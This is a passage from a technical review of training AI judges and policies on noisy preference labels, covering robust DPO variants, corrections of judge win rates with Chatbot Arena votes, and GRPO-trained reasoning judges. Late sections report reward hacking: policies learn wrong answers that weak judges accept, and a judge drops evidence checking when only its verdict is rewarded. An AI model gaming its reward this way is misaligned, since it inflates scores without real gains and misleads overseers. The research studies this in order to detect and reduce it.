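This is 0.44Δ² at a flip rate of 0.2 and 6Δ² at a rate of 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in what a simplified policy learns grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). Reaching the same guarantee then takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, as in the earlier table for random flips. The correction removes the bias that flips cause but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

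The corrected loss has a further problem when each pair has only one label. It keeps falling as the gap widens in the recorded direction, and the push to widen the gap never drops below e/(1 − 2e), which is one third at a flip rate e of 0.2. In ordinary DPO, this push fades to zero as the gap grows. Training with the corrected loss can therefore keep widening the gap on a wrong label if the model can memorise individual pairs.

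Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO did better than plain DPO and soft labels on film-review text and HH-RLHF with noisy labels. In PrefCleanBench, however, robust DPO scored 4.24, 3.66, 4.90 and 5.81 on the four uncleaned datasets, below plain DPO on each. Removing pairs by majority vote raised its scores, but they stayed below those of plain DPO on the uncleaned data. The method assumes that flips are random and that the developer knows their rate or can find it by trying several values. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for real datasets.

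### A flip probability for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* replaces the single flip rate with an estimate for each pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates this probability ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable the policy finds them, and their DPO scores. If p is the probability that the policy's scores give the recorded label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\big].$$

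The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, given that it may have been flipped. For the Rayleigh pair with ε = 0.2, the push is 0.13 if the label is right and 0.29 if it is wrong, which is about a third of a wrong label's push under ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the push reverses. Training starts with a warm-up, then alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip estimates.

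The researchers flipped labels based on the pairs' content and trained three policies. The table shows how often each policy's DPO scores ranked clean UltraFeedback pairs correctly, and its win rate against the model before DPO, counting ties as half a win.

| Policy and labels flipped | DPO accuracy | FA-DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none added | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
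| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

Robust DPO's accuracy fell to 47.7 percent with Pythia-1B at 40 percent flips, which is worse than guessing. This might be expected, since the method assumes random flips and these weren't random. FA-DPO did much better, but the test suited it. Labels were flipped according to a logistic formula based on features such as length, and FA-DPO fits a formula of the same kind. Although it used only the lengths, its estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Real errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. Without added flips, accuracy improved but the win rate didn't.

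FA-DPO also can't model one of the most common biases, raters wrongly favouring longer answers. Its features stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so they capture how much the lengths differ but not which answer the rater chose. With this bias, the errors are among the labels that favour the longer answer. If FA-DPO raises the estimated flip probability for those labels, it has to raise it by the same amount for labels that favour the shorter answer, even though those are more likely to be right.

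PLC-DPO uses the direction of the policy's own preference instead. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, Cho and colleagues compare each pair's DPO score gap with the recent average. A gap well above the average counts as evidence that the label is correct, a gap well below it as evidence that the label is flipped, and a gap near it as evidence of a tie. Training combines a loss for each of these three cases, weighted by the evidence, and the tie loss pulls the two scores together. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5 percent of comparisons with plain DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5 percent. The method assumes that a policy trained on noisy labels already ranks most mislabelled pairs correctly. That held for the flawed HH-RLHF pairs, but it fails when the labels are wrong because of a bias that the policy has learned.

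A simulation by Luo and colleagues suggests that such a bias is hard to remove. They made label flips more likely along a feature unrelated to the true preference, which turned the direction DPO learned away from the right one. Their reliability weights outperformed every other method they tried, but reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566.

### Leaving some labels out with optimal transport

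Pan and colleagues use a different method, published in May 2026, to train reward models on single answers labelled good or bad. It builds on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions. Matching answer $i$, with label $r_i$, to the prediction $\hat r_j$ for answer $j$ costs

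$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $z$ is an embedding of the prompt and answer, and ℓ measures the disagreement between label and prediction. A match is cheap when the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ and leaves out the part that fits worst. Suppose a sound answer has the label "bad", while the reward model predicts "good" for it and for similar answers. The answer then fits poorly with predictions for similar texts because the labels disagree, and with predictions of "bad" because the texts differ. It probably stays unmatched and has no effect on that training step. The reward model then trains on the matched answers, and the process repeats.

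Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured the average squared error on unaltered test labels. SelectiveRM lowered the error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods did almost as well, reaching 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. On HelpSteer, leaving out the worst-fitting matches without using text similarity was enough to lower the error to 0.065.

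The researchers also used the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies' safety. Qwen2.5-7B's safety scores on three benchmarks rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. The gains were modest but consistent, and Llama-2-7B showed them too.

The main tests used a small network trained on embeddings from an existing reward model, and these embeddings already contained much information about preferences. A developer also has to know roughly how many labels are wrong, because SelectiveRM works best when κ is close to the share of correct labels. SelectiveRM also assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar texts more often than wrong ones do. If labellers consistently overrate long answers, a wrong label on a long answer agrees with the labels of similar texts, so SelectiveRM may keep it and leave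 out a correct one.

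## Chatbot Arena votes used to correct a judge's errors

A developer can estimate how often people prefer one model to another without finding the individual wrong labels. An AI judge labels all the comparisons, and people label a small random sample of them. The developer uses the sample to estimate how often the judge errs, then corrects the judge's total. The human labels often come from Chatbot Arena, the public website whose votes Frick and colleagues also used to test reward models.

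### How Arena collects votes and what one is worth

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A or B, calling a tie, or marking both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The site's operators removed conversations that mentioned a model or company by name, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to score each model rather than each answer.

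People visit Chatbot Arena for free access to the models and have little reason to vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists three kinds of poor votes: careless votes, votes meant to promote a particular model, and arbitrary choices between answers that are hard to tell apart. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect bad voters by comparing each user's votes with earlier votes on the same models. At one setting, the test flagged 13 of 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users.

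To check Chatbot Arena's votes, graduate students judged a sample of battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, and looked up the facts. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the two models in every sampled battle. Two related platforms ran similar checks. Users of *BigCodeArena* (2025) compare programs they can run, and users of *VisionArena* (2024) ask about images.

| Votes checked | Users agree with experts | Experts agree with each other |
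|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, against Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| Chatbot Arena, against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| BigCodeArena | 80% and 86% | 83% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |

If every battle had a right answer and everyone's errors were independent, these figures would mean that 9 to 22 percent of the users' votes were wrong. But Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and the users' lower agreement mainly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

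Votes from different periods may also follow different standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Old votes are therefore a better guide to which model people prefer than to whether an answer is good enough.

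### Correcting the judge's total

Suppose people prefer model A in a share θ of the comparisons. This is A's true win rate, at least by the standard of the human votes. The judge has two hit rates: $q_1$ is how often it picks A when people prefer A, and $q_0$ is how often it picks B when people prefer B. It picks A correctly in the first group and by mistake in the second, so its observed win rate for A is

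$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p-(1-q_0)}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With $q_1$ = 0.8 and $q_0$ = 0.7, an observed 55 percent becomes (0.55 − 0.30)/0.50, or 50 percent. The judge favored A even though people had no overall preference. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

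The size and direction of the error depend on the true win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the true win rate at which a judge's errors cancel out, which is 60 percent in this example. The judge overstates win rates below 60 percent and understates those above it. For example, it turns a true 30 percent into 45 percent and a true 90 percent into 75 percent.

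A second approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's win rate without using the hit rates. The developer takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled comparisons and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones. If people choose A in 25 of 50 labelled comparisons and the judge chooses A in 28, the average difference is −6 percentage points. If the judge's win rate on the rest is 55 percent, the corrected rate is 49 percent. This works for any pattern of errors as long as the labelled comparisons are a random sample.

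A tuned version controls how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{L} + \lambda\,(\bar j_{U} - \bar j_{L}).$$

Here $\bar h_L$ is the win rate in the human-labelled sample, and $\bar j_L$ and $\bar j_U$ are the judge's win rates on the labelled and unlabelled comparisons. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the second approach. When λ is between 0 and 1, the estimate uses the judge's verdicts to correct for a labelled sample that happens to contain too many or too few wins for A.

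The best λ for the judge in the example is about 0.45, given 50 labelled comparisons, 450 unlabelled ones and an even match. The table gives the approximate width of a 90 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true win rate in 90 percent of repeated samples.

| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| The 50 human labels alone | 23 points |
| Hit-rate formula | 43 points |
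| Average difference | 24 points |
| Tuned average difference | 20 points |

The hit-rate formula gives a much less precise estimate than ignoring the judge does. It divides by 0.5, which doubles every sampling error, including the errors in the two hit rates. If $q_0 + q_1$ were 1, the judge's verdicts would contain no information about people's preferences and the formula would divide by zero.

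### Claude Opus 4 against three opponents

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on Arena votes from battles between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers hid all but a random 10 percent of the votes, which left 41 to 49 known labels per pairing. In the table, $q_1$ is the hit rate when people preferred Claude, and both hit rates come from one of these 10 percent samples.

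| Opponent | Battles | Claude's win rate | GPT-4o-mini ($q_1$, $q_0$) | GPT-5.2 ($q_1$, $q_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 493 | 52.3% | 0.69, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 414 | 49.6% | 0.81, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 494 | 45.1% | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.64, 0.50 |

The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits of the votes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the uncorrected interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate never contained the true value. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it almost always did, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. For Qwen's win rate, neither judge's uncorrected interval ever contained the true value.

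The tuned average difference and two other estimators that are equivalent to it in large samples gave the narrowest valid intervals, 27 to 30 points wide. The untuned version's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. The hit-rate formula's intervals always contained the true value, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded almost no possible values.

Even the best result, an interval 27 points wide, may be no improvement on the human votes alone, but the study doesn't make that comparison. For 41 to 49 human votes, the textbook formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points. The researchers calculated their intervals slightly differently, so the small gap doesn't show that the judges made the estimates worse, but there is no sign that they helped. An interval of 27 points is also too wide to distinguish a model that wins 45 percent of its battles from one that wins 55 percent.

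The hit rates differ a lot between opponents, although each is based on only about 20 to 25 votes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such differences make comparisons between models fragile, because a correction measured on one model may not hold for another. If the hit rates in the table are right, GPT-4o-mini would give Claude a win rate of about 62 percent against Qwen. Correcting that figure with the hit rates from the Gemini 2.5 Flash battles would raise it to 84 percent, even though people preferred Qwen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that estimates the judge's reliability together with the result and can let that reliability vary between kinds of output.

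### How many human labels a judge can save

The benefit of a judge depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge's verdicts, however many there are, can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This holds for any unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels and only the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

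If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, the judge is right 90 percent of the time, yet only half of its rejections are real errors. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels, ρ², is 0.44, so 100 human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as 180 human labels alone. High agreement doesn't guarantee a larger gain, because when nearly all answers are correct, a judge can agree with nearly all the labels by accepting nearly everything.

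In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, strong judges more than doubled the value of the labels only when they assessed the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' choices as the labels, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues note several ways around the limit. For example, judging may be easier than answering, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could quadruple the value of the labels. It also helps somewhat if the judge reports probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

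The limit of two doesn't strictly apply to close Arena match-ups, because the model's "accuracy" there is its win rate, about 50 percent, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The first formula still applies, and the hit rates in the Claude study give factors of only 1.02 to 1.28. A factor of 1.02 means that 49 votes against Qwen, combined with the judge's verdicts, would be worth at most 50 votes alone. In an even match with equal hit rates, a judge would have to agree with about 85 percent of the votes to make them worth twice as many. GPT-4 agreed with 76 percent of the Arena votes that Chiang and colleagues checked, which would give a factor of less than 1.4.

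### Keeping weak judges, and weighting votes

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, recommends keeping all available judges and using the labelled set to learn how much to trust each one, rather than to select the best. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, once its verdicts are reversed. In theory, adding a judge whose reliability is known cannot make the best possible prediction worse. Li's method weights each judge by its accuracy on the labelled pairs, then fits a curve that turns the combined score into a probability. In practice, judges whose verdicts are often unreadable or reliably worse than chance may still need to be removed.

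Tests of the method covered JudgeBench, LLMBar and both versions of RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, the average log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most, was 0.006 with all 174 reward models and 0.013 with the best five.

These figures are too high to trust. In one JudgeBench test, fitting the curve raised accuracy from 74.1 to 99.9 percent, but a curve that only rescales a score can't add information about which answer is right. Nearly all the labels probably had the same value, for example because the code always stored the better answer as 1. The curve could then learn to predict 1 whatever the judges chose. Before curve fitting, the five best judges were right on 79.3 percent of the JudgeBench pairs and the full panel on 73.9 percent. The theory still gives a reason to keep weak judges, but the experiment adds little evidence for doing so.

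Li also found that giving less weight to comparisons that seemed less reliable did not noticeably improve predictions. Li tried more than ten signals of reliability, including the rater's English proficiency, signs of fatigue and the number of reviews, on six preference datasets: MT-Bench, PRISM, UltraFeedback, OASST1 and two sets of Arena votes. On four datasets, even the best signal changed the log loss by no more than 0.0002, far below the 0.005 that Li had set as the smallest difference worth noticing. On UltraFeedback and the older Arena set, weighting made the predictions worse.

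This suggests that a developer can't expect much from discounting votes based on a rater's language or apparent tiredness. The votes may still vary in quality, since these signals may be poor at identifying the bad ones.

### When the trusted votes are wrong

Every correction described here moves the judge's result towards the votes, whether or not the votes are right. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 70 percent of battles, a perfect judge reports 70 percent, and a fifth of the human votes are flipped at random. The votes then give A a win rate of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62 percent. Both the hit-rate formula and the average difference would change the judge's correct figure to 62 percent, and more votes would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 70.

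Chiang and colleagues' expert check found a gap like this in real votes. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on the same battles.

| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | Arena users | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 79% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 76% | 83% | 89% |

If the experts are right, correcting GPT-4's verdicts with users' votes would bring the first result slightly closer to the truth and move the second further away. Both corrected results would understate GPT-4 Turbo's lead, by 6 to 13 points. Randomly flipped votes still leave the stronger model ahead, but a bias that many voters share may not, and the correction then passes that bias on to the judge's result.

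Noisy votes also limit how useful a judge can appear. If two models are evenly matched and a fifth of the votes are flipped, a perfect judge agrees with only 80 percent of the votes, and its factor under the formula is 1.6. A developer could mistake the effect of the noisy votes for a fault in the judge.

The remedy is to treat the users' votes as another imperfect judge. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to crowdworkers whose majority doesn't reliably match the intended labels. A developer can have experts label a random sample of the battles, then use those labels to correct for errors in both the votes and the AI judge's verdicts. The experts in the Arena check needed three to five minutes per battle, so labelling 300 battles would take one expert 15 to 25 hours.

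## A judge trained on known labels, and the models trained by that judge

The corrections in the Arena examples adjust a judge's totals without changing the judge. A developer can also train the judge on pairs whose labels come from an answer key or a construction rule. Reinforcement learning is now the main method for training judges that reason in writing. The trained judge often then supplies the rewards for training a policy, so a wrong label can affect first the judge and then the policy.

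### One update with the right label, and one with the wrong label

A reasoning judge reads the prompt and both answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict. In training it makes several attempts at the same pair, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

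$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{s}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and μ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $A_k$ more probable and the others less probable. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out that every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the verdict.

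Suppose a judge evaluates the pair about the blue sky eight times, picking the Rayleigh answer six times and the vague one twice. If the label is correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Verdict | Attempts | Advantage, right label | Advantage, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh answer | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Vague answer | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

With the flipped label, training makes the two mistaken attempts more probable, and reinforces each three times as strongly as it reinforces a correct attempt under the right label. One may have argued that a casual question deserves a casual answer, and the other that mentioning molecules is too technical. Training strengthens both arguments, and the judge may then use them on other pairs. The right label causes a milder version of this problem, because an attempt that chose the Rayleigh answer only for its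 length gets the same reward as one that checked the physics.

If all eight attempts agree, every reward is the same and the pair has no effect, whatever its label. By contrast, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a wrong label has the largest effect on the pairs that the model ranks most confidently. But if a judge picks the better answer in a pair 95 percent of the time, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one of its eight attempts is mistaken. If the label is wrong and exactly one attempt picks the worse answer, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65.

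Flipping a label turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which changes only the sign of each advantage. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the average gradient is 1 − 2e times its value without flips. Random flips shrink a majority's margin by the same factor. Wrong labels with a shared cause don't cancel out like this, and where they outnumber the right ones, the judge learns whatever reasoning leads to the wrong labels.

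### Wrong labels that a model can reach

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong labels into two kinds. A wrong label is "inactive" if the model never gives that answer, so every attempt is marked wrong and the example is wasted. It is "active" if the model sometimes gives that answer, which training then reinforces. A maths problem has countless wrong answers, so an error in the answer key may well be inactive. A judge has only two verdicts to choose from and will sometimes choose the wrong one, so most wrong labels on pairs are active.

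Researchers have measured how much wrong labels harm training on maths and science questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that models trained with up to 30 percent wrong labels did nearly as well in most settings as those trained on clean ones. The wrong labels there were the model's own most common mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of wrong labels, with measurable losses at 20 to 30 percent. These findings may be compatible, since a small loss can still be measurable. Robustness also depends on the model and the subject. In the first study, Qwen models tolerated 70 percent wrong labels in maths and science but got worse at 50 percent on graph problems.

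Even inactive labels can harm training when data is scarce. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems. It averaged 24.8 percent on six maths tests before training, 44.5 percent after training with a tenth of the labels wrong, and 38.7 percent with three-tenths wrong. They recovered nearly all of the loss by replacing a label with the model's own most common answer when that answer was stable and becoming more frequent. Applied to a judge, this method would replace labels with the judge's majority verdict, which would correct accidental errors but could also overwrite correct labels that go against the judge's existing bias.

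### Self-Taught Evaluators: a good answer to another question

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without any human preference labels. They had a Mixtral model answer 20,582 user prompts that called for reasoning. For each prompt, the model then wrote a related but different prompt and a good answer to it, which became the rejected answer to the original prompt. RewardBench 2 later used much the same method for its focus items.

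For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 judgments and kept one whose verdict matched the label, discarding the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgments, without reinforcement learning, and used the improved judge to produce the next round's judgments. The judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 83.9 percent after one round and to 88.3 percent after five.

Discarding a pair only when none of the judge's 15 judgments match its label removes few wrong labels. Suppose a rewritten prompt is so close to the original that the "worse" answer is actually better, and the judge prefers that answer 90 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 judgments will match the wrong label 79 percent of the time. The pair then stays in the data, along with the reasoning from one of the judge's mistakes. Even with a judge that is right 99 percent of the time, 14 percent of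 such pairs would stay in.

When the researchers trained the judge on about 10,000 human-labelled HelpSteer2 pairs instead, it scored 85.6 percent after one round and 87.0 at best. The constructed pairs did slightly better in the end, but their lead came from the chat sections. On hard chat pairs, the judge trained on constructed pairs scored 84.2 percent and the best HelpSteer2 judge 77.2, while on reasoning the HelpSteer2 judge led by 85.1 to 81.0. Some of RewardBench's hard chat pairs also use an answer to an altered question as the rejected one, so the judge trained on constructed pairs may partly have learned to recognise how such pairs are made. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better answer, its agreement with them rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 percent.

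### J1: checkable and uncheckable prompts together

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models with GRPO on 22,000 pairs. Of these, 17,000 were made with altered prompts, and 5,000 were maths pairs whose rejected answer does not match the known solution. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. On JudgeBench, a model is scored correct on a pair only if it gives the right verdict with the answers in both orders.

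| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, checkable questions | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE, Chatbot Arena votes | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The larger judge improved by 7 points on PPE's checkable questions and by less than half a point on the Arena votes. Noise in the votes can't easily explain the difference, because even if a fifth of them were flipped at random, a real gain of 7 points would still show up as about 4. Training on pairs with a clearly worse answer seems to teach a judge to find errors, which is only part of what voters care about.

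Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter judge with a stricter reward, given only when it judged a pair correctly with the answers in both orders. This raised its JudgeBench score from 42.0 to 45.4 percent. Another version scored each answer separately and was rewarded when the chosen answer got the higher score. It reached 57.7 percent on JudgeBench and gave both answers the same score on 8 percent of the pairs.

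One of their comparisons mainly shows how much results can vary by chance. They tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. In GRPO this should make no difference if every attempt ends in a readable verdict, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation give the same advantages for rewards of 1 and −1 as for 1 and 0. The results still differed by 3 points on JudgeBench and 6 on a 205-pair test of instruction-following, so gains of that size from a single run deserve caution.

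### Learning from the reasons as well

A judge can learn to match the labels while its reasoning gets worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with those HelpSteer3's raters had written. They had a language model split each rater's explanation into separate points and count how many the judge had also made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched about half as many of the raters' points.

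The researchers then trained a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters. When only the verdict earned a reward, the judge went from matching 25 percent of the raters' points to matching 21 percent. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Checking evidence takes effort and earned no extra reward, so the judge apparently stopped doing it.

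Their remedy multiplies the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the points that match the rater's come first. The judge then matched 37 percent of the raters' points and scored 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7 percent for verdict-only training. This reward should also reduce the effect of a rater clicking the wrong answer but writing sound reasons for the right one, because the judge can't easily match both the click and the reasons. It would not help if the rater's reasons contain the same bias as the label.

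Hong and colleagues' method, from September 2026, uses the raters' notes more directly. The judge reads a pair without the note and writes its assessment. The same model then sees the note too and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in that assessment. Training moves the probabilities the judge gives without the note towards those it gives with the note. In a sample of assessments, the words that named and defined the criteria made up 17 percent of the tokens but accounted for 44 percent of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The notes thus mostly change which criteria the judge considers, and a single reward for the verdict can't isolate that change.

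The researchers found that using every token did not work best, so they left out the 70 percent of positions where the note most increased the model's certainty. They suspected that the judge was learning particular phrases from these positions. The table compares this method with verdict-only reinforcement learning for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

| Test | Verdict only | Learning from notes |
|---|---|---|
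| RM-Bench chat | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2 factuality | 71.8% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2 focus | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| RewardBench 2 mathematics | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 92.4% | 88.4% |

The gains are on tasks where the judge has to decide what matters. They are also on subsets where Land and Bikel flagged many labels as suspect. The overall average over the two benchmarks rose by 2.2 points. The method also depends on the notes, and Hong and colleagues warn that the judge may learn nothing useful from a generic note.

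After ties and multilingual pairs were removed from HelpSteer3, about 35 percent of the remaining rows were exact duplicates. Of the 1,553 distinct validation rows that remained, 918 also appeared in the training data. A developer who uses the original split would therefore test a judge mostly on pairs it has already seen, and a judge that had memorised wrong labels from those pairs would get credit for them.

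A reward for consistency doesn't need a label, so wrong labels can't corrupt it, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge first to follow a written standard, then to ignore changes in order, length and format, and finally to give verdicts that agree with its separate scores for the two answers. Its agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent, and leaving out any one of the three stages lowered agreement by 1 to 3 points.

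### How a judge's errors reach the policy

When the judge supplies rewards, its mistakes affect the policy much as wrong labels affect the judge. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a maths problem, two of them right, and the judge accepts those two and one wrong answer. All three get the same advantage, +1.29. The policy would learn nothing from random mistakes, but if the judge tends to accept a particular kind of wrong answer, the policy writes more answers of that kind. Pan and colleagues describe the same effect for reward models trained on noisy preferences, where policy training amplifies the reward model's errors.

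A judge's error rate before a policy is trained against it is therefore a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If half of the policy's answers are right, the judge accepts 60 percent overall. If training then shifts the policy's wrong answers to ones that the judge accepts 80 percent of the time, acceptance rises to 85 percent with no gain in accuracy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes tracking the difference between acceptance and accuracy, which grows from 10 to 35 points in this example. This requires a set of correct answers that neither the judge nor the policy sees.

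*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured both quantities on school maths problems. The judges saw each solution without the reference answer, and they were no longer being trained, so only the policy changed. The table shows results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters before and after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
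| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| True answers | 61% → 65% | |

The last row is a control in which the policy trained on the true answers. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points on a larger test (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could have learned more than it did from the judges. A smaller policy showed no clear gain even with true answers, so the judges can't be blamed for its lack of improvement. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end. These models are small, and stronger judges may be harder to fool.

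### One strong model as the gold standard

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so a researcher can't check a judge's scores against the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses scores from one strong model as its gold standard. That model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to 100,000 prompts from Ai2's Tulu 3 preference data, producing about 164,000 training examples. In the main experiment, each example is a single answer with its score.

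The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning. They then trained with GRPO on a reward that depends on the gold score $s$ and the judge's score $\hat s$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}.$$

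If the gold score is 9, an answer of 7 earns 0.95 and an answer of 2 earns 0.40. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output in a readable form.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on about 117,000 other prompts. Throughout training, the judge and the gold standard scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. The training judges' scores climbed close to the maximum of 9 in nearly every run, but the gold scores differed sharply. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set, with 100 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance.

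| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Same, with written criteria from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |

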